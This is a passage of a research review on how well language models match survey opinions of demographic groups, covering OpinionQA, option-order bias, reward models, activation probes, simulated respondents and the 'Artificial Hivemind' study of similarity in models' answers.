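$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With $T = 0.001$, they raised every share to the power of 1,000, which effectively turns a 40/30/20/10 split into 100/0/0/0. A model that answers 99/1/0/0 scores 0.67 against the original split and 0.997 against the exaggerated one.

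On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the exaggerated versions of liberal and moderate opinion. Its answers almost completely left out the views of the many Democrats who disagree with the most common Democratic answer. Recording only the model's top answer to each question would hide this omission and make the model appear to represent Democrats very well.

The formula for preference training predicts something like this when the penalty is small. But text-davinci-003's training details aren't public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether that is what happened.

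### Asking a model to answer as someone else

If a model's default answers don't suit a group, a user could ask it to answer as a member of that group. Santurkar and colleagues tried this for 22 groups, using 500 questions on which the groups often disagreed. They used three kinds of prompt: a previous survey question with the group's answer filled in, a short written self-description, and an instruction to pretend to belong to the group.

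When told to answer as a member of a particular group, most of the models moved somewhat closer to that group, but none of the gaps between groups disappeared. Davinci scored 0.877 when told to answer as a person without a high-school diploma and 0.853 as a graduate. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.773 as a liberal and 0.748 as a conservative. The prompts usually raised all the groups' scores by a similar amount, so the groups that had scored higher by default still did.

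Even this modest improvement is probably an overestimate. For each question, the researchers kept whichever of the three prompts brought the model closest to the group's real answers. Even if a model's answers only varied randomly with the wording, the best of three attempts would tend to beat a single default answer. Users also can't choose prompts this way, because they don't know the group's answers in advance.

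The group a model matches best can also change with the subject. The researchers sorted the questions into 23 topics and checked how often a model's best match on a topic was also its best match overall. This happened 39 to 62 percent of the time. For example, text-davinci-002 and 003 generally leaned liberal but matched conservatives better on religion.

### Whether the annotators explain the shift

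Santurkar and colleagues point out that OpenAI's fine-tuned models best matched the views of groups resembling the young, mostly graduate annotators in OpenAI's InstructGPT survey. They note the lack of annotators over 65, and suggest that widowed people and frequent worshippers may be hard to recruit through the usual crowd-work companies. In a footnote to the longer version of the paper, they add that they can't tell from their results who trained these models, because OpenAI had not published the data or the annotators' details for its commercial products.

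The footnote's caution is justified because the resemblance is a correlation across a few models, and four of the five fine-tuned ones came from one company. Those four probably shared instructions, customers' requests and staff as well as annotators, and any of these could have caused the shift. OpenAI also built text-davinci-002 on a different base model, code-davinci-002, so comparing it with davinci mixes the effect of the annotators with that of different pretraining.

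The annotators resemble liberal, wealthy American graduates less than the comparison suggests. OpenAI's survey results don't cover income, politics or religion, and few respondents were American. A young graduate in Manila or Dhaka may share some opinions with one in Boston, but OpinionQA can't be used to test this because it has no data on people outside the United States.

Age was one of the most unevenly distributed characteristics in the annotator survey. But the age gap was smaller in the fine-tuned model, and it should have been larger if young annotators had pushed the models away from older people's opinions. The score for people over 65 was 0.025 below the score for people under 30 in davinci, and 0.002 below it in the fine-tuned model, text-davinci-003. When the researchers shuffled the order of the options, the gaps were 0.031 and 0.017.

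Education fits the explanation better, since text-davinci-003 did move towards graduates compared with other groups. A proper test would train copies of one base model on different people's judgements and then give each copy the poll. Ali and colleagues trained such copies but didn't measure their opinions. Another approach is to poll the reward models, as *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) does.

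### Whether the answers are opinions at all

A more basic doubt is whether a model's choice of letter depends much on the question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), surveyed 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, in almost exactly the way OpinionQA does. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. These ask about facts, such as a person's sex, whether they have health insurance and whether they have given birth in the past year. They compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people.

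The models had a strong tendency to choose the letter A. For a question with $k$ options, the researchers measured this by asking the question with the options in different orders and calculating

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

A model whose choices depended only on the content would score zero, because each answer would appear next to the letter A equally often. All the models showed a substantial bias, which was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Some of these gave the same letter nearly every time. Fine-tuned models were about as biased as base models.

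The researchers suspected that models choose A because it is also a common word at the start of English sentences. To test this, they relabelled option B as "I", an even more common first word, and small models switched to choosing I. When they used letters such as R, S and N as labels, the models' preference for particular letters weakened somewhat, but they became more sensitive to an option's position in the list.

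To cancel out these biases, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked each question with the options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders for long lists, and averaged the answers. In their example, the question about giving birth, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.82 and "no" 0.11 when "yes" is option A. When "no" is option A, it gives "no" 0.80 and "yes" 0.15. With each pair rescaled to total 100 percent, "yes" gets 88 percent in the first order and 16 percent in the second. Either order alone would suggest that the model had a firm view, but the average is 52 percent.

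After this correction, base models of every size split their answers almost evenly on nearly every question. People split evenly on some questions, such as their sex, and hardly at all on others, such as whether they have just given birth. Fine-tuned models varied more from question to question but were still much closer to an even split than to the census. Even GPT-4, the best match, was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

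A model has no sex or health insurance, so an even split on these questions isn't unreasonable. But the researchers got very similar results when they repeated the test on the Pew questions from OpinionQA and on two international opinion surveys.

### Why an even split favours some groups

If a model spreads its answers evenly across the options on every question, its score for a group depends only on how evenly that group's members are divided. It would score higher for the group in the earlier example, which splits 40/30/20/10, than for a group that mostly agrees and splits 70/20/7/3.

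| Model's answers | Score for the divided group (40/30/20/10) | Score for the group that mostly agrees (70/20/7/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 99/1/0/0 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

The model with the even spread seems to represent the divided group much better, even though it has no information about either group and both groups have the same favourite answer. Someone who saw only the scores might look for the divided group's writing in the training data and not realise that the difference came from how much its members disagree.

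This can produce large differences on real polls. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses 59 four-option questions about the economy from one of the Pew surveys in OpinionQA to calculate how far an even split across the options lies from several groups' answers. Converted into OpinionQA's score, the results are 0.76 for Democrats and 0.83 for Republicans, so a program that picked answers at random would look distinctly Republican on these questions.

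Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern behind OpinionQA's results. Among the income, ideology and religious groups in the Pew surveys, people on low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics gave answers closest to an even split, and the base models seemed to represent these groups best. Among the age and marital groups, people over 65 and widowed people gave answers furthest from an even split, and all the models seemed to represent them badly. The researchers write that this "partially explains" the earlier findings.

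OpinionQA's figures on refusals suggest the same thing. People refused to answer the Pew questions about 1.5 percent of the time, but the four base models gave the "Refused" option 13 to 21 percent of the probability. An even split over five letters would give it 20 percent. That looks more like spreading probability over the letters than reluctance to discuss politics.

The table may also explain why the age gap nearly vanished in text-davinci-003. A model that puts all its probability on one answer scores better for a group that mostly agrees, provided that answer is the group's most common one. Older people's answers are more concentrated than younger people's, so a more confident model could score relatively better for them without moving closer to their opinions. So neither the gap in the base models nor its later disappearance is good evidence of how well a model represents older people.

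### Which findings survive

The claim that base models reflect the opinions of poorer, moderate and Christian Americans is the most affected. An even split would produce much the same ranking, so the result can't show whose web pages the models learned from. For the same reason, the test doesn't establish that the models represent older and widowed people badly, though they may. That finding has been one of the paper's most widely repeated. Stanford HAI's *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), a brief for policymakers from the university's AI institute, lists both groups among those whose views models reflect poorly.

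The objection strengthens the finding that the models matched the public poorly. If a model's answers to these questions are no closer to people's answers than an even split is, they are a poor substitute for a poll of any group.

The finding that text-davinci-003 put nearly all its probability on one option also holds, since an even spread can't produce a figure of 99 percent. The finding about which option it favored is less secure, because a bias toward a particular letter could have decided some of its answers.

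The shift of OpenAI's models towards liberals and graduates is harder to judge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest, with some evidence, that it could also come from the order of the options. On the Pew questions, three large chat models from Meta (Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct) initially departed from the pattern that an even split predicts, but they looked much like their base models once the researchers averaged over different orders. The team didn't run OpenAI's models on these questions because it would have cost too much, so they never tested the shift in the models where Santurkar and colleagues had found it.

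Santurkar and colleagues ran such a test by repeating the whole experiment with the options in a random order, and the shift remained. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.069 higher for liberals than for very conservative people, compared with 0.060 in the original order. It scored 0.039 higher for postgraduates than for people who hadn't finished high school, up from 0.032.

The study shuffled each question's answer options only once, which is a weaker check than averaging over many random orders. Still, a preference for one letter is unlikely to explain the result. After a shuffle, a model that always chose A would be picking options at random. On a four-option question, a random pick scores 0.50 on average against a person who chose an option at either end of the scale and 0.67 against a person who chose one of the middle two. For random picks to produce a gap of 0.069, liberals would have to choose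 middle options about 41 percentage points more often than very conservative people. A difference in the content of the model's answers seems more plausible, at least for text-davinci-003, although this result doesn't show whether annotators caused that difference.

Later researchers have confirmed that the order of options affects models' answers, though the direction of the effect varies. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that a small Microsoft model favoured options near the end of the list, and that reversing the options changed its average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to *GYROval* (2026), telling a model the options are in random order doesn't remove the bias, so anyone who can see only a model's written answers has to ask each question in several orders.

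Another solution is to remove the letters and have models answer in their own words. Grief-Albert and colleagues did this 100 times for each Pew question, then used another model to match each reply to one of Pew's options. The three base models, from the Qwen and Olmo families, came closer to people's answers than an even split across the options did in 20 of 21 comparisons. By a stricter measure, which gives no credit for choosing a neighbouring option, they did so in only 11. The fine-tuned versions did worse than the base models every time. So base models seem to pick up something about how opinions are distributed, even if this barely shows in the letters they choose.

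## Reward models and newer chat models tested on opinion polls

OpenAI's fine-tuned models of 2022 seemed to match graduates' opinions better than those of people with less schooling, but Santurkar and colleagues couldn't show that annotators were the cause. Reward models offer a more direct test, because a lean in the preferences they learn from should appear in their scores.

### Polling seven reward models

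*Reward Model Perspectives* tests seven open reward models that did well on a public leaderboard. A reward model can't choose an option, but it can score one. The study paired each of 493 OpinionQA questions with each of its possible answers, recorded the score $r$ for every pair, and turned the scores into an opinion distribution with the softmax function:

$$P(\omega \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,\omega)}}{\sum_{c} e^{r(q,c)}}$$

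Here $q$ is the question, $\omega$ is one answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The study then used OpinionQA's score to compare these distributions with the poll results.

How closely a reward model matched people depended mostly on which model it was. But the seven models largely matched the same groups better and the same groups worse. The correlation between two models' rankings of the groups averaged 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The rankings were much more similar for some characteristics than for others.

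| Characteristic | Average rank correlation between models |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.91 |
| Political party | 0.83 |
| Age | 0.80 |
| Region | 0.45 |
| Education | 0.42 |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.30 |
| US citizenship | 0.05 |

Overall, the models best matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

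This looks like the opposite of the 2023 result. Different annotators could explain part of the change, but probably not all of it. The seven models have similar rankings even though they learned from several sources of preferences, and at least one of them, Starling, learned from another model's judgements.

The kind of model may matter too. A reward model does not go through the step that pushes a chat model towards a single answer, so it may behave more like GPT-3's base version, which also matched the opinions of people with less schooling better than those of postgraduates.

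The most likely explanation is the measure. Softmax gives answers nearly equal shares when their scores are close and very unequal shares when they are far apart, and the spread of scores differs between reward models. In this invented example, two reward models rank four answers in the same order, but the second model's scores are ten times as large. The two groups are those from the earlier example about even splits.

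| Scores for the four answers | Shares after softmax | Match with the divided group (40/30/20/10) | Match with the group that mostly agrees (70/20/7/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 33/27/22/18 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 10, 8, 6, 4 | 86/12/2/0 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Both models prefer the same answers, but the first seems to represent the divided group and the second seems to represent the united one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that people on low incomes were among the most evenly divided in the Pew surveys, so reward models with closely spaced scores would seem to favour them. *Reward Model Perspectives* doesn't compare its models with an even split, so it can't rule this out. Its result is weak evidence that reward models favour people with less schooling, and it doesn't support the idea that human feedback generally favours graduates.

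A better-controlled study does find a lean towards graduates, though in labelling rather than polls. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open models rate POPQUORN's comments and emails and a set of tweets, then compared each model's spread of ratings with those of different groups of annotators. When the prompt didn't describe the rater, every model was closest to annotators with a college degree, averaged over the three tasks. Most were also closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones.

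Occhipinti and colleagues checked their group comparisons by testing whether a model's most likely rating was also the group's most common one. This measure ignores how spread out the ratings are, so the results are unlikely to be explained by how evenly each group's ratings were split. But base models also leaned towards college graduates, so preference training can't be the only source of that lean.

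### What a model's internal numbers contain

All of these tests measure only a model's output. Each layer of the model turns the prompt into long lists of numbers called activations, and a last step, the unembedding, converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token. The activations may contain information about a group's opinions that does not appear in the answer.

In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang looked for such information in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt named one of 22 demographic groups and then asked a poll question. Without changing the model, the researchers trained a probe, a small regression that predicts from the model's activations how the group really answered. They tested the probe on questions not used in its training.

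The probe's predictions were 52 to 66 percent closer to people's answers than the model's own next-token probabilities were, measured by KL divergence. The useful information appeared in the middle layers, and the researchers traced the gap to the unembedding. They also found internal features that respond to particular groups, and changing these features moved the model's answers towards or away from those groups' views.

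"Knowledge" may be too strong a word for all of this, because the probe learns from real poll results and could get some of its advantage from learning what polls usually look like, for example that people seldom all agree. A probe could learn that and still be poor at telling one group from another.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, separates these possibilities in one model, Mistral 7B. For 169 groups defined by two characteristics, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, he measured how far apart each pair of groups was in the Pew surveys and in the model's activations, then correlated the two sets of distances. A high correlation means groups with similar opinions lie close together in the model's activations.

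After correcting for the search across many parts of the model, the correlation in the best part was 0.59 to 0.63 for groups defined by age and party, 0.58 to 0.63 for education and income, and only 0.21 to 0.32 for race and religion. The model therefore has a fairly good internal representation of some groups.

The model hardly uses that map. When Robbani replaced the entire identity in the prompt with another, the predicted answers moved by less than 2 percent of their error, and not reliably towards the new group's real answers. If the predictions were 30 percentage points off, the swap would move them by about half a point. He also trained a probe on a single component of the model. The probe's predictions were 21 to 31 percent closer to the survey than the model's answers were, but they recovered almost none of the order of the groups on individual questions. This supports the suspicion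 that a probe can get much closer to the survey by predicting a typical spread of opinion.

### Asking a model for an estimate

A user who can't read a chat model's activations can still ask it what percentage of a group would choose each option. Grief-Albert and colleagues call this estimation. They compare it with emulation, in which the model answers many times as a member of the group and the researchers count the replies. The table shows the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the Pew survey, averaged over the public as a whole and six groups.

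| Model | Error when estimating | Error when playing members |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 24% | 26% |
| Qwen3 14B, chat | 21% | 46% |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 28% | 25% |
| Olmo 3 7B, chat | 29% | 37% |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 22% | 27% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, chat | 19% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | not tested |
| Even split | 27% | 27% |

Further training made two of the three models better at estimating poll answers, but all three much worse at role-playing people. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in 2026, had about half the error of guessing that answers were evenly split.

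Newer models estimate a group's survey answers well when they start from the national result. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 a country's overall answers to a survey question and asked the models to adjust those answers for one group, such as an age band or education level. Among 382 group differences too large to be sampling noise, the two models got the direction right 79 to 83 percent of the time, counting an unchanged figure as half right. Their average error was about 6 percent.

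Much of that accuracy comes from the national figure, because most groups don't differ much from their country as a whole. A simple statistical model that only adjusts the national result by each group's usual difference from it got 77 percent of the directions right, with an error of 6.8 percent. Imam sells a competing model, which scored 84 percent, so he had no commercial reason to favor Claude.

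A model's estimates can also match a country's answers by coincidence. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked Olmo 3.1 32B to estimate the percentage of people giving each answer to questions from the World Values Survey, without naming a country. Of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia had the second closest answers to the model's estimates, about as close as those of the United States, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be split almost evenly across the options, and so were the model's estimates.

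When Liu and colleagues did name the country, three open models' written percentages scored 0.84 to 0.88 on OpinionQA's measure, and their next-token probabilities scored 0.77 to 0.80. The two methods were about equally good at picking a country's most common answer, so the written percentages scored higher because their spread across the answers was more realistic.

### Asking a model to play a person

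Companies already sell panels of simulated respondents, which depend on a model role-playing people. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, play 640 invented Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region. The simulated citizens chose between two positions on each of eight questions about the environment and the low birth rate. The researchers compared the results with two national surveys.

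The simulated groups were 29 percentage points away from the real ones on average, and no group came closer than 21 points. In 110 comparisons of which of two groups favoured a position more, the simulation matched the direction of the real difference in 49 and reversed it in 51, and the other ten were ties. It did no better on the 39 real differences of more than 5 points, matching 14 and reversing 19.

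The simulated citizens within each group were also too alike. On the original questionnaire, which let people pick two options, two simulated citizens with the same sex, age band, education and region chose the same pair 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real respondents matched in the same ways.

The average gap was 41 points when the prompt gave no identity. Giving the person's sex, age, education and region reduced it to 30 points, but a full life story did no better, with a gap of 31. Five other models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, did about as badly, and none got the direction right in more than half of the comparisons.

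Giving models real respondents' details doesn't solve the problem either. Chuyao Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small open models play people from the European Social Survey, 685 from each of 30 countries. Within a country, the simulated and real answers correlated at 0.028 at best, while predictions from a regression on five demographic facts reached 0.210.

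The models did better at ranking countries, almost entirely because the profiles they were given included the country's name. Adding the name to a profile of age and gender raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. A wrong name gave worse results than no name. Even with the correct name, the models ranked countries only about as well as an average of the neighbouring countries' real results, and that average came much closer to the actual figures.

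Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, tested whether simulated group differences come from the person or from the demographic label. They gave 14 models eight earlier survey answers from a real American and asked for the probability of each answer to a new question. In some runs they added that person's full demographic profile, and in others a stranger's. The group differences in the predictions mostly followed the group named in the prompt rather than the respondent's real group.

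This undermines a common check on simulated panels, whether they reproduce known differences between groups. A model can pass that check even if its output depends mostly on the word "Republican" and very little on the person's earlier answers.

Even when given the right profile, the models made groups look more alike than they are. They preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but understated or reversed differences in attitudes towards government and inequality. The errors were worst for groups defined by religion or ethnic origin, and larger models made them too.

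### Why good estimates and poor role-play can coexist

A model can estimate a group's opinions well by describing how they are spread, but to play the group well, it has to reproduce that spread across separate replies. Suppose a model has learned that 55 percent of younger people and 45 percent of older people support a policy. Its estimate will be exactly right if it states those two figures. But if it plays 100 people from each group and always gives the likelier answer, every younger person supports the policy and every older person opposes it, which widens the gap between the groups from 10 points to 100.

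Giving everyone in a simulated group the majority's answer can also hide a difference. If 70 percent of one group and 55 percent of the other actually support the policy, everyone in both simulated groups supports it and the 15-point gap vanishes. This may help explain why Grief-Albert and colleagues found that chat models roughly doubled the distances between groups, while Wang, Shan and Ku found differences that were too small, although both studies used questions from the same Pew survey. The methods also differed, since only Wang, Shan and Ku showed the models people's earlier answers.

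The split between the two abilities appears within single models. Liu and colleagues asked three open models to respond as a typical member of a national group. On 37 percent of questions, the answer with the highest written percentage differed from the answer with the highest next-token probability. A model can therefore list one view as the most common in a country but give another when answering as someone from that country.

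Preference training probably contributes, since it doesn't reward variety. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest another reason: a base model can continue text in the voice of many kinds of people, whereas a chat model has learned to be one helpful assistant, so it may be playing an assistant who is playing a voter. They acknowledge that a simple loss of randomness could explain their results equally well. But increasing the randomness didn't restore the variety, and the overlap in two-word phrases among the chat models' replies was still 8 to 14 times that among the base models' replies.

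Repeating the likelier answer can't explain why differences among the simulated Koreans were reversed. If a question has two options and the model's underlying percentages are correct, repeating the likelier answer can exaggerate or hide a difference between groups, but it can't reverse it. The model must also be attributing the wrong opinions to some groups.

Occhipinti and colleagues found this in their experiments. In the POPQUORN dataset, Black annotators rated comments slightly more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the fine-tuned models to rate as a Black annotator raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings differed from the average by only 0.003, yet telling the models to rate as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators rated the politeness of emails lower than average, but telling the models to rate as an Asian annotator raised their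 ratings.

Telling a fine-tuned model to answer as a Black, Asian or female annotator made its offensiveness ratings match that group's less closely than giving it no instruction did. The drop in agreement was largest for Black women. The same instructions mostly brought base models' ratings closer to the groups' ratings. Companies don't release the base versions of their most advanced models, so outsiders can't check whether the instructions would help those too.

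### What the results show about age and education

Models that role-play survey respondents can make older people seem to oppose a policy that most of them favor. One of the Korean questions asked whether protecting the environment calls for tougher penalties or for voluntary efforts first. Among real respondents, 53 percent of those aged 60 and over preferred penalties, compared with 49 percent of those aged 19 to 29. Among the simulated citizens, only 32 percent of those aged 60 and over preferred penalties, the lowest share of any age group.

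Further training may also change whose judgements a model resembles by default. In Occhipinti and colleagues' labelling tasks, base models generally came closest to the oldest annotators, who were in their sixties, while most fine-tuned models came closest to the youngest, aged 18 to 24. This shift would be expected if young annotators had shaped the later training, but the pattern varied by task and the study didn't examine who had annotated the data for that training. Naming an age band in the prompt had no detectable effect on the fine-tuned models.

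There is less reason to think that information about older people is missing altogether. Robbani's map of groups by age and party was among the most accurate he found, although party may explain much of that accuracy. Claude's estimates for European groups were also usually right, but Imam reports a combined result for all kinds of groups, so the estimates could be less accurate for age groups.

Training a model on older people's own writing is another option, if a developer can find enough of it. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* tests an existing model trained on Reddit forums where members of particular groups answer questions. Its "old people" are those born in or before 1980, so some were only in their forties. Across all the groups tested, this model matched people's answers to single questions better than role-play did, but neither method reproduced how people's opinions on different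 questions are related.

The results for education are mixed. Reward models best matched the poll answers of people with less schooling, on a measure that favours groups whose members disagree, while models rating text came closest to people with a college degree. Telling a fine-tuned model to rate as someone with a high-school education brought it slightly closer to that group, but telling it to rate as someone with a graduate degree moved it slightly further away.

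Adding education doesn't reliably help either. In the European simulations, adding education, occupation and income to a profile that already named the country made the ranking of countries worse, and income seems to have caused most of the decline. Robbani's map by education and income also looks weaker after he controls for how the groups are worded. Phrases such as "less than $30,000" and "$100,000 or more" already have an order, and removing the effect of similar wording reduced the correlation at one fixed point in the model to 0.35.

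None of these studies polled copies of one model that had each been trained on a different group's preferences. The claim that chat models moved towards graduates' opinions because their annotators had degrees is therefore still based mainly on OpenAI's models from 2022.

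## Infinity-Chat: how alike the answers of different models are

Unlike poll questions, most requests to a chatbot don't come with a short list of answers. People ask for a poem, a slogan or a gift idea for an uncle, and thousands of different replies would do. If models from different companies reply to such requests in much the same way, a user gains little by trying several of them.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how alike different models' answers are using Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reanalyzed its data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and concluded that the published evidence did not establish the reported similarity.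 Part of the original finding holds up despite their criticism, and newer comparisons with human answers support that part better than the original evidence did.

### Scoring a metaphor about time

Jiang and colleagues drew the requests from WildChat, the record of ChatGPT conversations that also supplied part of Olmo 3's instruction-tuning data. They kept non-toxic English requests of 15 to 200 characters and used GPT-4o to pick out those that allow many good answers. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026), where several of the researchers work, 58 percent of these requests were for creative content and 15 percent were for ideas.

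The researchers gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, so the set-up did not force models to repeat answers.

One request became the paper's best-known example: "Write a metaphor involving time." Twenty-five models answered it 50 times each, which makes 1,250 answers. An embedding model from OpenAI turned every answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar content. For two lists $a$ and $b$, the cosine similarity is

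$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the lists' overall size. Identical texts score 1.

A model's 50 answers form 1,225 pairs, and the average score over those pairs measures how repetitive the answers are. To measure similarity between two models, the researchers compared each of one model's answers with each of the other's, which gives 2,500 pairs.

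The average similarity among a model's own answers to the same request was above 0.8 for 79 percent of the combinations of model and request. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated requests usually scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two models returned identical mottos, and different models' descriptions of an iPhone case shared whole phrases.

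Yulia Tsvetkov, one of the researchers, told the Allen School that this convergence raises concerns about shared blind spots and correlated errors. Infinity-Chat can't be used to test for errors, though, because its requests have no wrong answers.

### One river and a long tail

Jiang and colleagues wrote that the time metaphors "form just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They based this on a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues made similar plots for their own data and found that the two dimensions kept only 25 to 41 percent of the variation between answers.

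They also ran three clustering algorithms on the fuller embeddings. These found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic, and coarse enough settings did produce two clusters on the original answers. Results that vary this much are weak evidence about the number of ideas.

A simpler test is to read what each answer compares time to. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label the comparison in 750 new answers from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. It also labelled 2,150 of the original answers, which came from 43 open models and were shared by Jiang and colleagues.

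| Time compared to | New answers | Original answers |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

Some answers contain several metaphors, so they can count in more than one row. A second copy of the labelling model, run without the first labels, gave the same label for 198 of 200 answers when checking whether a river was present.

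So there was no second cluster. There was one dominant image, followed by many rare ones. This correction makes the answers look more alike than the original description did. Schaeffer and colleagues measure the variety with an effective number of images,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of image $i$. Two equally common images give exactly 2. Among the 617 new answers that committed to a single metaphor, 85 percent used a river and the effective number was 1.86.

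The rare images suggest that models can produce alternatives if someone asks in the right way. But many of these images come from a few models that replied with lists of metaphors. In the new answers, 26 of the 37 images appeared only in answers that gave more than one metaphor. In the original data, 66 of the 144 images appeared only in one Qwen model's brainstorming lists.

Jiang and colleagues released a revision of their paper in October 2026. It doesn't cite the re-analysis, but it now describes two "visually prominent regions" in the plot.

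Time was also an unusually uniform topic. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors about eleven other topics, chosen before they collected any answers. The table shows some of their results, with diversity scores converted into average similarity.

| Topic | Average similarity of all answers | Share giving the most common idea |
|---|---|---|
| The Internet | 0.72 | 62.5% |
| Change | 0.72 | 71.5% |
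| Time | 0.70 | 68% |
| Hope | 0.68 | 24% |
| Travel | 0.65 | 42% |
| Nature | 0.60 | 23% |
| Food | 0.57 | 24% |

Two-thirds of the metaphors about time share an idea, but only about a quarter of those about nature or food do, so the result for time doesn't hold for every topic. The table also shows a weakness in the similarity score. Metaphors about hope score as more alike than metaphors about travel, even though the ones about hope contain more varied ideas.

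### What to compare the score with

The 0.1 or 0.2 for unrelated requests is too low a baseline for judging a similarity of 0.8. It comes from comparing texts such as a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph on what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two people who answered the same request in the same language would easily score higher, however different their ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that use different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified these pairs by clustering the embeddings for 50 requests and, separately, by having Claude Fable 5 label the ideas for 15 requests.

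| Pairs answering the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, by language-model labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported them | 81% | 61% |

Between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas pass the 0.8 threshold, so passing it doesn't prove that two answers say the same thing. Cosine similarity is only a modest guide here, since a pair that shares an idea scores higher than a pair that doesn't about 73 percent of the time.

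Different sets of answers can also produce the same average similarity. Suppose two river metaphors typically score 0.87, and a river metaphor and a thief metaphor score 0.70. A model that writes 40 river metaphors and 10 thief metaphors then averages 0.81, and so might a model that writes only river metaphors but varies the wording more.

Some of the effect remains under the stricter baseline, as same-request pairs exceed 0.8 similarity between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas. But Jiang and colleagues' 61 percent comes from pairs written by the same model, while the different-idea pairs mix many models. The remaining gap is therefore better evidence that each model repeats itself than that different models give similar answers.

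The stricter baseline may also be too strict. Models wrote all the different-idea pairs, so any style that models share raises the baseline. A reader might reasonably count a shared style, such as the same tidy phrasing, as part of the sameness.

Jiang and colleagues had another measure aimed directly at agreement between models. For each request they took the 50 answers most similar to one another, out of 1,250, and counted the models that wrote them. The average was about eight. If every model kept to its own territory, the count would be 1. If a model's identity made no difference at all, a random draw of 50 answers would include about

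$$25\left(1-\binom{1200}{50}\Big/\binom{1250}{50}\right)\approx 21.9$$

models. Eight lies between the two, and nobody knows what 25 varied writers would score.

The revised *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that the unrelated requests are "not a matched baseline". Peter and colleagues' baseline is instead the range of topics a base model mentions when given the same prompts. They argue that this baseline is cautious because a base model already contains only part of what people have written. Comparing against it isolates what later training removes, but can't show whether models are more alike than people are.

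### Comparisons with human answers

Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Schaeffer and colleagues compared the models with people. This is a serious gap because people have likened time to a river at least since Heraclitus, so models that nearly all do the same may be faithfully reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but dropped the pilot because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

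Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, got around this by using OpenAssistant2, an existing collection of chat prompts with answers written by volunteers. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages, with about three human answers per prompt, and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 23 open models. They used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues.

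| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From different models | 0.750 |
| From different people | 0.657 |

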